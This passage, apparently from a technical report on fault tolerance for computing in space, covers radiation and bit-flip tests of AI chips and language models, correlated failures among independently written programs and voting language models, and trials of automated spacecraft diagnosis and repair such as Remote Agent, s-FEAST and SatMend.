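Which part was most sensitive to radiation depended on the type of damage. Gradual damage appeared first in the high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips packaged with the processor. This memory began to show irregularities in stress tests after 2,000 rad, almost three times the mission dose. All the other tests still ran correctly at 15,000 rad, the highest dose tried, although only one chip received that dose.

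Single particles caused the most trouble in the processor's logic and on-chip memory, where they produced silent errors (wrong results with no alarm). Dividing the dose per event by the orbital dose rate of 150 rad a year gives the average time between events in orbit.

| Event | Average dose per event | Average wait in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error in an AI workload | 17 rad | 6 weeks |
| High-bandwidth memory error too large to correct | 44 rad | 3.5 months |
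| Crash or reboot from the host's memory | 400 rad | 2.7 years |
| Crash or reboot from the host's processor | 450 rad | 3 years |
| System crash from the TPU | 5,000 rad | 33 years |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that this is roughly one silent error per 3 million answers, if a chip gives one answer a second. They think that is probably acceptable for answering questions, but say the effect on training needs more study. A training run on 10,000 such chips would have a silent error about every six minutes.

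These waits are averages. If storms brought half of the dose in 1 percent of the time, as in the earlier memory example, about four of a chip's nine silent errors a year would fall within four days. The test also showed little about how flips cluster in the high-bandwidth memory. The memory's firmware reports corrected errors only above a threshold set by the manufacturer, so the team could not compare the numbers of corrected and uncorrectable errors.

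Google has since sent four of these TPUs into orbit on a prototype satellite, which launched on 1 October 2026 (Rojas, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, 2026). On 30 October, Beals announced the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit (*We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, 2026). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, had already trained a small language model in space, according to *Space-CIM* (2026).

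A response from a chip shows that it survived the launch, but measuring its error rate will take much longer. If the beam figures hold for the prototype, four TPUs running continuously would have a silent error about every ten days. Collecting 25 errors, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20 percent, would take more than eight months. The beam at its weakest setting could produce 25 errors in under four hours.

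### Flipping bits in a running program

Software fault injection creates errors without radiation. A tool interrupts a running program at a chosen point, flips a bit, lets the program continue and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. Unlike in a beam test, the experimenter knows which bit flipped and when, and can repeat the same flip.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, tested six language models this way on an Nvidia A100 processor. The models were small, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). For each flip, the tool picked a random instruction and changed one bit in a value the instruction was about to use. The researchers counted any change in the generated text as an error, even if the new text meant the same thing.

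With one bit flip, 78.3 percent of runs finished with the correct output, and most of the others crashed. In a separate set of 18,000 single-flip runs, the researchers found 200 silent errors, or about one in 90 runs. With eight flips, 14.4 percent of runs finished correctly, close to the 14.1 percent (0.783⁸) expected if the errors were independent. The tool chose each flip separately, but one particle in orbit may flip several neighbouring bits, so this calculation might not hold there.

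### Why the exponent matters

Of the 200 silent errors, 89 percent came from wrong numbers and the rest from wrong memory addresses. The harm from a wrong number depends mainly on which of its bits flipped.

Neural networks store most numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. One common 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent (the power of two) and ten for the fraction. It stores 0.75 as 1.5 × 2⁻¹.

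| Bit flipped | Stored bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01110 1000000000 | 0.75 |
| Last bit of the fraction | 0 01110 100000000**1** | 0.7505 |
| First bit of the fraction | 0 01110 **0**000000000 | 0.5 |
| Sign | **1** 01110 1000000000 | −0.75 |
| Last bit of the exponent | 0 0111**1** 1000000000 | 1.5 |
| First bit of the exponent | 0 **1**1110 1000000000 | 49,152 |

Each layer of a network adds up thousands of products. An error of 0.0005 in one product barely changes the sum, but an error of 49,152 can outweigh all the other products. Most of a trained network's weights have a magnitude below 2. The first exponent bit of any such number is 0, so flipping it makes the number much larger.

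Formats with longer exponents allow even larger jumps. In one of Chai and colleagues' runs, flipping a single bit in a 32-bit number changed its value from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flips in the first exponent bit caused silent errors in up to 24 percent of runs, compared with less than 1 percent for the low-order bits. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in training, where only exponent flips measurably affected a model with 60 million parameters.

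Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested larger models and checked whether the answers were correct rather than whether the text had changed. Microsoft's Phi model answered 62.8 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly after a flip in the first exponent bit, but more than 80 percent after a flip in any other position.

The layer in which the flips occurred made less difference. On multiple-choice science questions, Phi scored between 81.3 and 82.2 percent after flips in its first 29 blocks of layers and just over 80 percent after flips in the last three. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to later layers damping early errors, which can't happen when an error occurs near the end.

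Chai and colleagues also found a weak point in the final stage, which converts the model's calculations into words. But in one Llama model the first layer was highly vulnerable, with an error rate close to 30 percent. The two teams used different models, injection methods and definitions of an error, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. Still, protecting only the last few blocks of that Llama model would leave one of its weakest layers exposed.

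Average accuracy can also hide rare, severe failures. In each of 500 trials in *Rotated Robustness* (2026), researchers randomly flipped about three in every 10,000 weight bits in a small language model. In most trials the model predicted text almost as well as before, but in 26 it failed catastrophically. The researchers traced some such failures to a single bit.

To detect these errors, Huang and colleagues had the model generate the first word (or word fragment) of its answer twice and start again if the two versions differed. This caught 82 percent of the harmful flips and delayed the first word by only 3.4 percent. In most of the misses, the flip had corrupted the stored context that both attempts used, so both produced the same wrong word.

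### From injected errors to real ones

In an injection experiment, the designers choose which errors to inject and measure how a program responds. *ReaLM* (2025), for example, leaves out permanent faults because they are relatively easy to detect, and memory faults because error-correcting codes can deal with them. Google's beam test only partly supports this reasoning, because the codes in the high-bandwidth memory detected an error about every 44 rad but could not correct those errors.

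Huang and colleagues did include memory faults, testing one and two bit flips in the same weight. Phi's average score over 13 sets of tasks fell from 65.5 percent without faults to 64.0 percent with one flip and 61.9 percent with two. They left flips across several memory words for later work, although a single particle can cause them, particularly in interleaved memory.

The mix of outcomes also differs between methods. In Chai and colleagues' software tests, crashes outnumbered silent errors by more than 15 to one. In Google's beam tests, silent errors were about twice as common as crashes and uncorrectable memory errors combined. Some of the gap may come from the injection tool, which flips only values that an instruction is about to use. Many of those values are memory addresses, and a wrong address often stops the program. The chips are also very different, and *AI Infrastructure in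 Space* (2026) notes that the types of error radiation causes depend on a processor's architecture, memory and number format.

This difference affects which correction routine to build. A watchdog timer and a restart would handle most of the failures in the software tests but miss most of those in the beam. An injection experiment can't show which mix of failures to expect in orbit, because the experimenter chooses how many bits to flip and where. Predicting the mix requires a beam test of the actual chip or a long record from flight.

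Neither method is good at finding design mistakes. In both, engineers usually judge a run by comparing it with an undisturbed run of the same program. If a programmer has entered a limit in the wrong units, both runs will use the wrong limit and the outputs will match. To catch the mistake, engineers need a correct answer from somewhere other than the program they are testing.

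## Experiments on whether separate programs and models fail together

One way to check a program's answer is to compare it with the answer from a program that somebody else wrote from the same specification. The second program can expose a mistake only if it doesn't fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee showed in theory why separately written programs might fail together, and experimenters have since counted how often they do.

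### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known experiment is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), which tested 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. It produced 241 true-or-false results for each input, and a single wrong result counted as a failure.

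The students could consult textbooks but not each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a real system would take about 20 years to encounter a million unusual events like those the inputs represented.

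Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on only 9,656 inputs, just under 1 percent. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 127, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. The table breaks down the 1,255 inputs and gives expected numbers calculated from the programs' individual failure counts.

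| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected with independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.5 |
| 4 or more | 361 | 0.001 |

The total was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Contact between the students can't easily explain the result, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would have failed together on about 0.3 inputs on average.

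Four of the programmers had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but with limited precision they can give different answers in borderline cases. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

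Another shared mistake was in the test for whether three points lay on a straight line. More than one programmer checked only for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. How much the failures overlap therefore depends on the rest of each program as well as on the mistake.

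### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that the student programmers had followed no strict method, that the testing was too light, and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. They also pointed to an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which identical faults had been rare.

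Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted matching faults in the programs, not failures on the same input, and had published no test of independence. Different faults can cause programs to fail on the same input. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, some coincident failures came from mistakes in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs.

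They also disputed that UCLA's method had encouraged more variety. UCLA's specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms in detail, while theirs had left the choice of algorithms to the programmers. Their strongest evidence was a replication, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's. Those programs didn't fail independently either.

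Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever most of its programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. One critic objected that a wrong answer can win the vote only if programs agree on it. On a spacecraft, a split vote can trigger safe mode, except during events such as a landing.

### What different programs still gain

Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. In their experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for three that voted, about a 17-fold reduction. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold. In the NASA-led experiment, voting among three programs cut the average rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

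Voting helps because many mistakes affect only one program. In one of the 27 programs, a programmer typed the wrong index in a list of coordinates, which caused 1,297 failures. Two programs without that mistake would outvote the faulty one.

Designers can also use a second program only to detect errors. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two different programs on separate processors controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew could continue safely using backup procedures. This method works without determining which program is right, provided there is a safe way to continue without either.

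*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later with AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little human help. The agent, the underlying model and the programming language were varied. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, 27 of those 48 programs never failed, but two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

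Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of the remaining failures seem to have one source, since the published figures fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. The most common mistake was calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

Any group of three that includes at least two of those 18 programs fails on all 419 inputs. A program chosen at random has a 37.5 percent chance of containing the shared flaw, and a random group of three has a 31 percent chance that most of its programs contain it. For a group of nine, the chance is still 19 percent. Voting removed nearly all the other failures, including thousands from the worst program, but it gave little protection against the shared flaw.

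A broader test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) gave a similar result. Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 competition problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all five, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain. Changing the programming language helped less than changing the model, and changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference.

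The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input allowed. This is a problem for correction routines, which run mostly in unusual conditions. The strongest pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97 when their programs voted, below the 0.98 that one of them achieved alone.

### Language models that answer the same question

Designers could also ask several language models to diagnose a fault and take the majority answer. Tests on other subjects show how often such models are wrong together. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5 percent correctly, and the majority vote was correct on 84.3 percent.

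The vote was more accurate than most of the models in it, which averaged about 75 percent. But a vote among 15 independent models with that average accuracy would have reached about 98 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so wrong votes accumulated on one option instead of being split among several. The weaker models could also outvote the few strong ones.

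On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group has the knowledge but voting can't extract it. This is weak evidence, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time. A system would also need some way of recognising a correct answer to benefit from it.

If the answers are numbers, a system can average them instead of voting, so that errors in opposite directions cancel. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested this with 15 models and 529 estimation questions. It measured each error in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high had an error of 1.

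Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.591. By the formula for effective votes, 30 answers from different models count as about 1.65 independent ones. When one model answered repeatedly, the correlation was 0.906, so 30 answers count as only 1.10 independent ones.

Suppose the true value is one million, and a model's answers scatter around ten million. Averaging 30 of them gives a steadier estimate, but it is still about ten times too high. In the experiment, combining 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent. If the answers had scattered around the true values, combining them would have reduced the error by at least 74 percent.

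Three rounds of debate among the models in a team reduced the spread of their answers by 93 percent but left their shared error almost unchanged.

### Choosing how many votes to require

A majority vote is not always the best rule. Suppose five models check each command before a spacecraft carries it out. If a harmful command could end the mission and rejecting a good one would cause only a day's delay, requiring four approvals may be safer than requiring three.

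Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this idea with 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. On half of the items, Li and Hai measured how often each model was wrong and how strongly the models' errors were correlated. They used those figures to choose how many approvals to require to minimise the expected loss from mistakes, then tested their choices on the other half.

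| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Plain majority | 60.25 |
| Costs considered, errors assumed independent | 52.50 |
| Costs considered, measured correlations included | 50.77 |

The full method reduced the loss by 15.7 percent compared with plain majority voting. Most of this gain came from considering how serious each of the two kinds of mistake is. Measuring the correlations contributed 1.73 of the 9.48 points, although it changed the chosen threshold in about 41 percent of cases.

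Li and Hai found that repeated answers from one model usually had an estimated correlation close to 1, and that a majority vote of three such answers was hardly better than a single answer. Changing the voting threshold cannot make such similar answers independent.

### A million steps without an error

Yet in November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* described a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks by voting among repeated answers from one small model. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

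Cognizant (2025), whose AI laboratory developed the system with the University of Texas at Austin, reports that the leading reasoning models of the time, working alone, failed completely beyond about eight disks. The new system used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheaper model that doesn't produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

The system divided the puzzle into single moves and used separate calls to the model for each one. For every move, it collected answers until one led every other by a set margin of three votes. This took three answers if they all agreed and more if any differed.

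Before counting the answers, the system also discarded any that were unusually long or in the wrong format and asked again. Such answers were more likely to contain faulty reasoning. Discarding them made the remaining answers more accurate and removed some of the errors that tended to occur together.

The effect of the voting rule can be calculated. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, the answers are independent, and all the wrong ones agree, which is the worst case. With a required lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

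1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*).

| Accuracy of one answer | Expected wrong moves without voting | Expected wrong moves with a lead of three | Chance of a perfect run with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 105,000 | 1,440 | Almost zero |
| 99 percent | 10,500 | 1.1 | 34 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 1,050 | 0.001 | 99.9 percent |

The extra accuracy requires little more than three answers per move when the model is usually right. But the whole puzzle still takes over three million calls to the model, which might be too many for a spacecraft with little power.

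Extra votes do harm if the model is usually wrong about a particular move, as they do on inputs that most programs get wrong. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, that answer wins 77 percent of the time if the winner needs a lead of three votes, and 98 percent of the time if it needs a lead of ten. One such move among the million would probably have made the run fail.

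The puzzle seems to have contained no moves of that kind. Each position on the shortest path has one correct next move, and the moves are all similar in difficulty. When the model got a move wrong on one attempt, it usually got it right on the next, so wrong moves didn't keep winning the vote.

This also explains why repeated answers can be nearly useless in one experiment and very effective in another. The correlation of 0.906 in the estimation study arose because a model's typical error varied greatly from question to question. A model that is 99.9 percent accurate on every move has no such variation, so its errors coincide only by chance.

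*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between slips in reasoning and gaps in knowledge. A slip may disappear when the model tries again, but a model that lacks a fact tends to give the same wrong answer each time. The paper brings together earlier results and offers no way to predict which kind of error a task will produce.

When a model diagnoses a spacecraft fault, checking whether a voltage is below its limit is a small step with a clear answer, so comparing repeated answers could correct an occasional slip. Working out why the voltage fell may depend on a fact the model doesn't know, and its answers could then agree on the wrong cause. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, so success on it is weak evidence that the method would work on faults nobody foresaw.

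### What to measure before relying on votes

Before a remote system relies on votes, its designers need to know how often enough voters will be wrong together to decide the result. For two voters that check whether a claim is true, the chance that both accept a false one is again the product of their error rates plus the covariance. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the covariance as

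ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their individual error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

If two voters are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong at once 3.7 percent of the time. Halving the correlation reduces this to 2.4 percent, while halving both error rates reduces it to 1.7 percent. A designer who replaces an accurate model with a weaker but more different one may therefore have more shared errors.

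Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families made little difference to how often both were wrong. In one set of tests, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the models' judgements, the share rose slightly.

Correlations between pairs aren't enough to predict how often a vote among three or more members will be wrong. The two imaginary groups earlier, for example, had the same correlation but different majority error rates. Designers should run the whole group on the same inputs, count how often the vote is wrong, and compare that error rate with the best single member's. They should also record whether members that are wrong give the same answer or different ones, because a split vote can trigger safe mode.

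The test inputs need to include the conditions in which the system will vote, such as damaged sensors, several alarms at once and faults close to a landing. The correct answers for these inputs must come from a source other than the voters. Designers should count failures separately for each kind of condition, since many easy cases can hide a condition in which most voters are wrong.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a vote is wrong less than once in a million inputs, engineers need about three million representative inputs without a single wrong vote. For critical aircraft systems, the usual limit is one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence between programs at that level of reliability.

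After launch, a system can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues have two models judge both a claim and its opposite. If both models accept that a pump is working and that it isn't, they have certainly made a shared error. But two models that consistently mistake a broken pump for a working one would pass this check.

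## Trials of automated diagnosis and repair

Most spacecraft respond to a symptom with a prepared list of steps and leave the diagnosis to people on Earth. Engineers have built programs that work out what has broken and then choose or write the repair. They have tested these programs on a deep-space probe, a robot gliding over a laboratory floor and simulated satellites, using faults they had chosen in advance.

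### Comparing expected with observed behaviour

In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent operate Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. Operators gave it goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, instead of a timed list of commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the program's three main parts. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an executive sent the commands, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone checked whether the craft had responded as it should.

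Livingstone used a model of the hardware in which each component could be in one of a few states. A switch, for example, could be on, off, stuck on or stuck off. After each command, Livingstone predicted roughly what the sensors should read. If the readings didn't match, it searched for the most likely combination of component states that explained them. It then searched the same model for the most efficient way to get the craft into the state the plan required.

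Suppose the executive turns off a camera. The model predicts that the switch sensor will read "off" and the current sensor will read zero, but they read "on" and 0.3 amps. One wrong sensor can't explain both readings, so either the switch has stuck or both sensors are wrong. If a switch sticks once in 10,000 operations and each sensor fails independently once in 1,000, both sensors fail together once in a million, so a stuck switch is a hundred times as likely.

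That ranking depends on whether the errors are independent. If a tenth of the sensor failures came from a shared cause, such as a fault in the electronics that read both sensors, the sensors would fail together about once in 10,000. The two explanations would then be equally likely, and a program that assumed independence would be far too confident in its diagnosis.

Every component also had an "unknown" state, which let Livingstone detect that a part had failed even if nobody had foreseen how. Some repairs didn't need a full diagnosis. For example, an error in the craft's orientation might show that one of two thruster valves had stuck shut, but not which one. The same change of control mode would deal with either fault.

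Repairs can have side effects, so Remote Agent had to check them against the rest of the plan. On Deep Space 1, the pivots for the engine and for the solar panels shared a circuit board. Restarting the board to free the engine would briefly interrupt control of the panels.

When no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the craft on standby and requested a new plan that allowed for the broken part. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce one, which is acceptable between planets but not during a landing. The craft's ordinary fault protection stayed on throughout. Its limits were slightly wider than Remote Agent's, so Remote Agent would respond first. If Remote Agent didn't fix the problem in time, the ordinary routines would shut it down and take over.

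### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

The team couldn't count on a part breaking during the experiment, so they simulated faults by feeding Remote Agent false readings. In the first run, which began on 17 May, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. After failing to turn the camera off, Remote Agent made a new plan that left it on. The scenario also included a device that stopped communicating and needed a reset, and a thruster valve that stuck shut.

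On the morning of 18 May, Remote Agent failed to stop the ion engine on schedule. Two concurrent parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, a condition called deadlock. The programmers had left out a safeguard to keep the two from interfering with each other, and the deadlock occurred only if they reached a certain point in the wrong order. The craft was in no danger, but the team stopped the experiment with about 70 percent of its objectives met.

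The deadlock had never occurred in thousands of runs of the same code on the ground. But even if flight conditions matched those on the ground, 3,000 runs without a deadlock would show with 95 percent confidence only that it happens less than once in 1,000 runs.

The team found the cause by late that afternoon and wrote a patch. Deep Space 1's managers decided not to send it because there had been too little time to test it. Instead, the team designed a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives and tested it overnight. The deadlock was unlikely to recur in such a short run, and they prepared a procedure in case it did. Before the flight, they had similarly rejected 18 of 66 proposed software changes, increasingly because they could no longer retest the whole system after each one.

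The second run, on 21 May, included three simulated failures and met the remaining objectives. But a message containing a sensor value never reached Remote Agent, so its estimate of the engine's state was wrong. The error did no harm. Bernard and colleagues note that resending the sensor values at regular intervals would have prevented the problem. Like Dijkstra's self-stabilising systems, such a design recovers without needing to detect the error.

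JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reported the trial as a success, and it did succeed as a test of diagnosis. But the deadlock and the lost message were real faults in the software and its connections, outside the hardware that Livingstone was diagnosing. People on the ground found the deadlock.

Livingstone kept only one diagnosis at a time, which later readings could show to be wrong. According to Tech Briefs, its successor, Livingstone2, tracks several and can revise an earlier one. *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* reports that NASA tried Livingstone2 on its Earth Observing-1 satellite, again with simulated faults.

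Another JPL project deals with overlapping faults. In *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments*, Fesq, Sternberg and colleagues (2025) connected a diagnosis program to a simulated spacecraft with spare sensors and actuators. When several parts fail at once, the system checks whether enough working parts remain to control the craft. If so, it continues in a reduced mode instead of entering safe mode.

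### Manoeuvres that tell faults apart

Livingstone diagnosed faults from the readings that ordinary commands produced, and sometimes those readings can't distinguish between two faults. A craft coasting towards a comet moves the same way whether or not its braking thrusters work. If they have failed, this won't show until the craft tries to brake, when it may be too late to do anything else.

Active diagnosis means acting on the system to find out what is wrong with it. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) describes using it before a fault to check a satellite's health, and after a fault to find the exact cause. It is an option during a fault only if the satellite can wait for the result. The tests must disturb normal work as little as possible, and they must not cause a collision when the satellite is near another object.

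In 2024, researchers at the California Institute of Technology published s-FEAST, a planner that takes both the information and the danger into account. Ragan (2025) explains the method in *Planning for an Uncertain Future*. The planner starts with a list of possible faults and a probability for each. For each fault, it also keeps a separate estimate of the craft's position and motion, assuming that fault is the real one. After each manoeuvre, it raises the probabilities of the faults that best predicted the measurements.

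With 40 equally likely faults, each starts with a probability of 2.5 percent. If the craft fires a thruster and turns, and only ten of the faults would allow that turn, those ten rise to 10 percent each and the other 30 fall to zero. Real measurements are noisy, so the probabilities usually change more gradually.

To choose a manoeuvre, s-FEAST simulates many possible sequences of thruster firings and the measurements that might follow, spending most of its time on the promising ones. It scores each sequence on its safety and on how little doubt it leaves about the fault. In a four-step plan, a safe step scores between 0.8 and 1 point, depending on how much it reveals, and an unsafe step scores nothing. Four safe steps therefore score at least 3.2 points, which is more than a plan with an unsafe step can score, since its maximum is 3 however much it reveals.

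A step counts as safe if the craft has at least a 90 percent chance of avoiding every hazard. Calculating that chance exactly would take too long, so the planner samples 100 possible positions of the craft and measures how far each is from danger. It accepts the step if the average distance is at least 3.2 times the standard deviation. This rule comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but is very cautious for some. If the distances followed a normal distribution, a step that just passed would have a 0.08 percent chance of being unsafe, well below the 10 percent allowed.

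The Caltech team tested s-FEAST on a robot that floats on a cushion of air above a flat floor. They disabled both of its braking thrusters and sent it towards a model comet. The robot hit the comet when it used a version of the planner that did not account for safety. s-FEAST steered the robot around the comet while narrowing down the fault, then turned it so that its working thrusters could slow it. Running on a small computer, s-FEAST had 0.78 seconds to plan each step, enough to simulate about 85 possible futures.

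Ragan also ran 1,000 simulated trials for each method with the craft on a similar collision course. In one set, both braking thrusters were dead. In the other, they had lost 80 percent of their thrust and the forward thrusters were stuck on at 10 percent. The table gives the share of trials in which the craft avoided the obstacle and stayed within the permitted area.

| Method | Braking thrusters dead | Braking thrusters weak, forward thrusters stuck on |
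|---|---|---|
| s-FEAST, 200 simulated futures per step | 77.8 percent | 84.9 percent |
| s-FEAST, 80 simulated futures per step | 62.4 percent | 69.9 percent |
| Safety check one step ahead, assuming the likeliest fault | 39.7 percent | 3.6 percent |
| Safe path several steps ahead, assuming the likeliest fault | 35.4 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Most informative safe step, looking one step ahead | 0.5 percent | 1.1 percent |
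| Random manoeuvres | 0.4 percent | 0.5 percent |

The methods that assumed the most likely fault did not test that assumption, so the real fault often became apparent only when the craft tried to avoid the obstacle. s-FEAST was much safer, but its safety depended on computing power. When it simulated about as many futures as the robot could handle, the craft still failed in roughly a third of the trials. The successful run on the laboratory floor therefore shows that the method can work on real hardware, but not that it is reliable.

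The method also requires the real fault to be on the list. Ragan suggests extending it to ranges of possible faults, and notes that the planner depends on an accurate model of the craft. Even on the laboratory floor, the team had to correct the model for leftover friction. Caltech reports that the team also successfully adapted the planner to a tracked ground vehicle.

### Diagnosis by camera and in groups

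Moving can also help diagnose a faulty camera. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) simulated a spacecraft near an asteroid and found that a fault's effect on image processing varied with the viewpoint. The diagnostic program therefore turns the craft towards views that should make the possible faults easier to distinguish.

Gupta, Bhardwaj and colleagues took a more passive approach in *Information-Driven Fault Detection and Identification For Multi-Agent Spacecraft Systems* (2025). They simulated several spacecraft circling a satellite to inspect it, and calculated a single score for how much the group should have learned about the satellite's surface, given each craft's position and camera. A gap between the expected and actual scores reveals a fault. The way the score changes with each craft's position and direction helps to distinguish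 camera faults from faults in thrusters or position sensors.

*Global Task-aware Fault Detection, Identification For On-Orbit Multi-Spacecraft Collaborative Inspection* (2025) describes an alarm whose threshold changes during the inspection, because the amount of surface the craft can see varies. The alarm also has to respond to scores that are better than expected, as well as worse. In one simulation, a faulty actuator improved the group's score, and the program still detected the fault. An alarm that responded only to poor results would have missed it, and the fault might have done harm later.

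### Language models that repair satellite software

Livingstone and s-FEAST choose among actions that engineers have described in advance. Fixing a mistake in a program may require new code, which until recently only people could write. *SatMend* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models on the ground could write that code and deliver it to a group of satellites during a short contact.

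In the simulation, 16 to 64 satellites fly close together, and each runs two programs, one of them faulty. All traffic from the ground enters through one gateway satellite, which forwards it to the others. If the gateway's forwarding program fails, the ground can't reach the other satellites until it repairs that program through a separate updater. The deadline is ten minutes. Contact lasts for the first 90 seconds, and two of the six constellations have a second window about a minute later.

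SatMend runs two language-model sessions at a time. Satellites often run different versions of the same program, so each session handles all the affected versions of a program and carries its findings from one to the next. Each session reads the source code, runs checks on the satellites and decides whether to change the code, restart the program or restore its settings.

In one recorded session, several satellites raised alarms and the gateway passed only one of five checks. The model repaired the gateway first. One satellite then proved healthy, as its alarm had come only from the broken connection. Another still failed four of its five checks and needed its own repair.

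SatMend shares reasoning across versions but builds and tests each one separately, and any further change to the code requires a new test. Before delivery, it confirms which version each satellite is running. It sends each repair as soon as it is ready, while the model works on the next one. Once a complete package and its instructions reach the gateway, the satellites can install and check it without further contact with the ground.

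Luo and colleagues compared SatMend with two conventional rules and four other ways of organising a language model's work. All the language-model methods used the same model.

| Method | Programs restored within 600 seconds, out of 224 |
|---|---|
| Restart rule | 18 |
| Fault table (restart or restore settings) | 36 |
| SWE-agent | 40 |
| Agentless | 77 |
| SWE-Search | 115 |
| RepairAgent | 124 |
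| SatMend | 192 |

The conventional rules could not have matched SatMend, because 140 of the 224 cases came from mistakes in the code, which neither rule can change. They could restore at most 84. The fault table restored 36 programs in the three constellations with a working gateway, exactly the number with errors in their working memory or settings, and none where the gateway was broken.

SatMend repaired all 140 programs with coding errors but only 52 of the 84 with other errors, slightly fewer than SWE-Search's 56. All of its failures occurred in one constellation of 64 satellites with a broken gateway, where it restored 32 of 64 programs. It never tried to correct 16 of the rest, and its attempts on the other 16 failed. A restart or restored settings could have fixed these errors, so running a fault table alongside the language model once the gateway works again might repair some of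 the programs SatMend did not.

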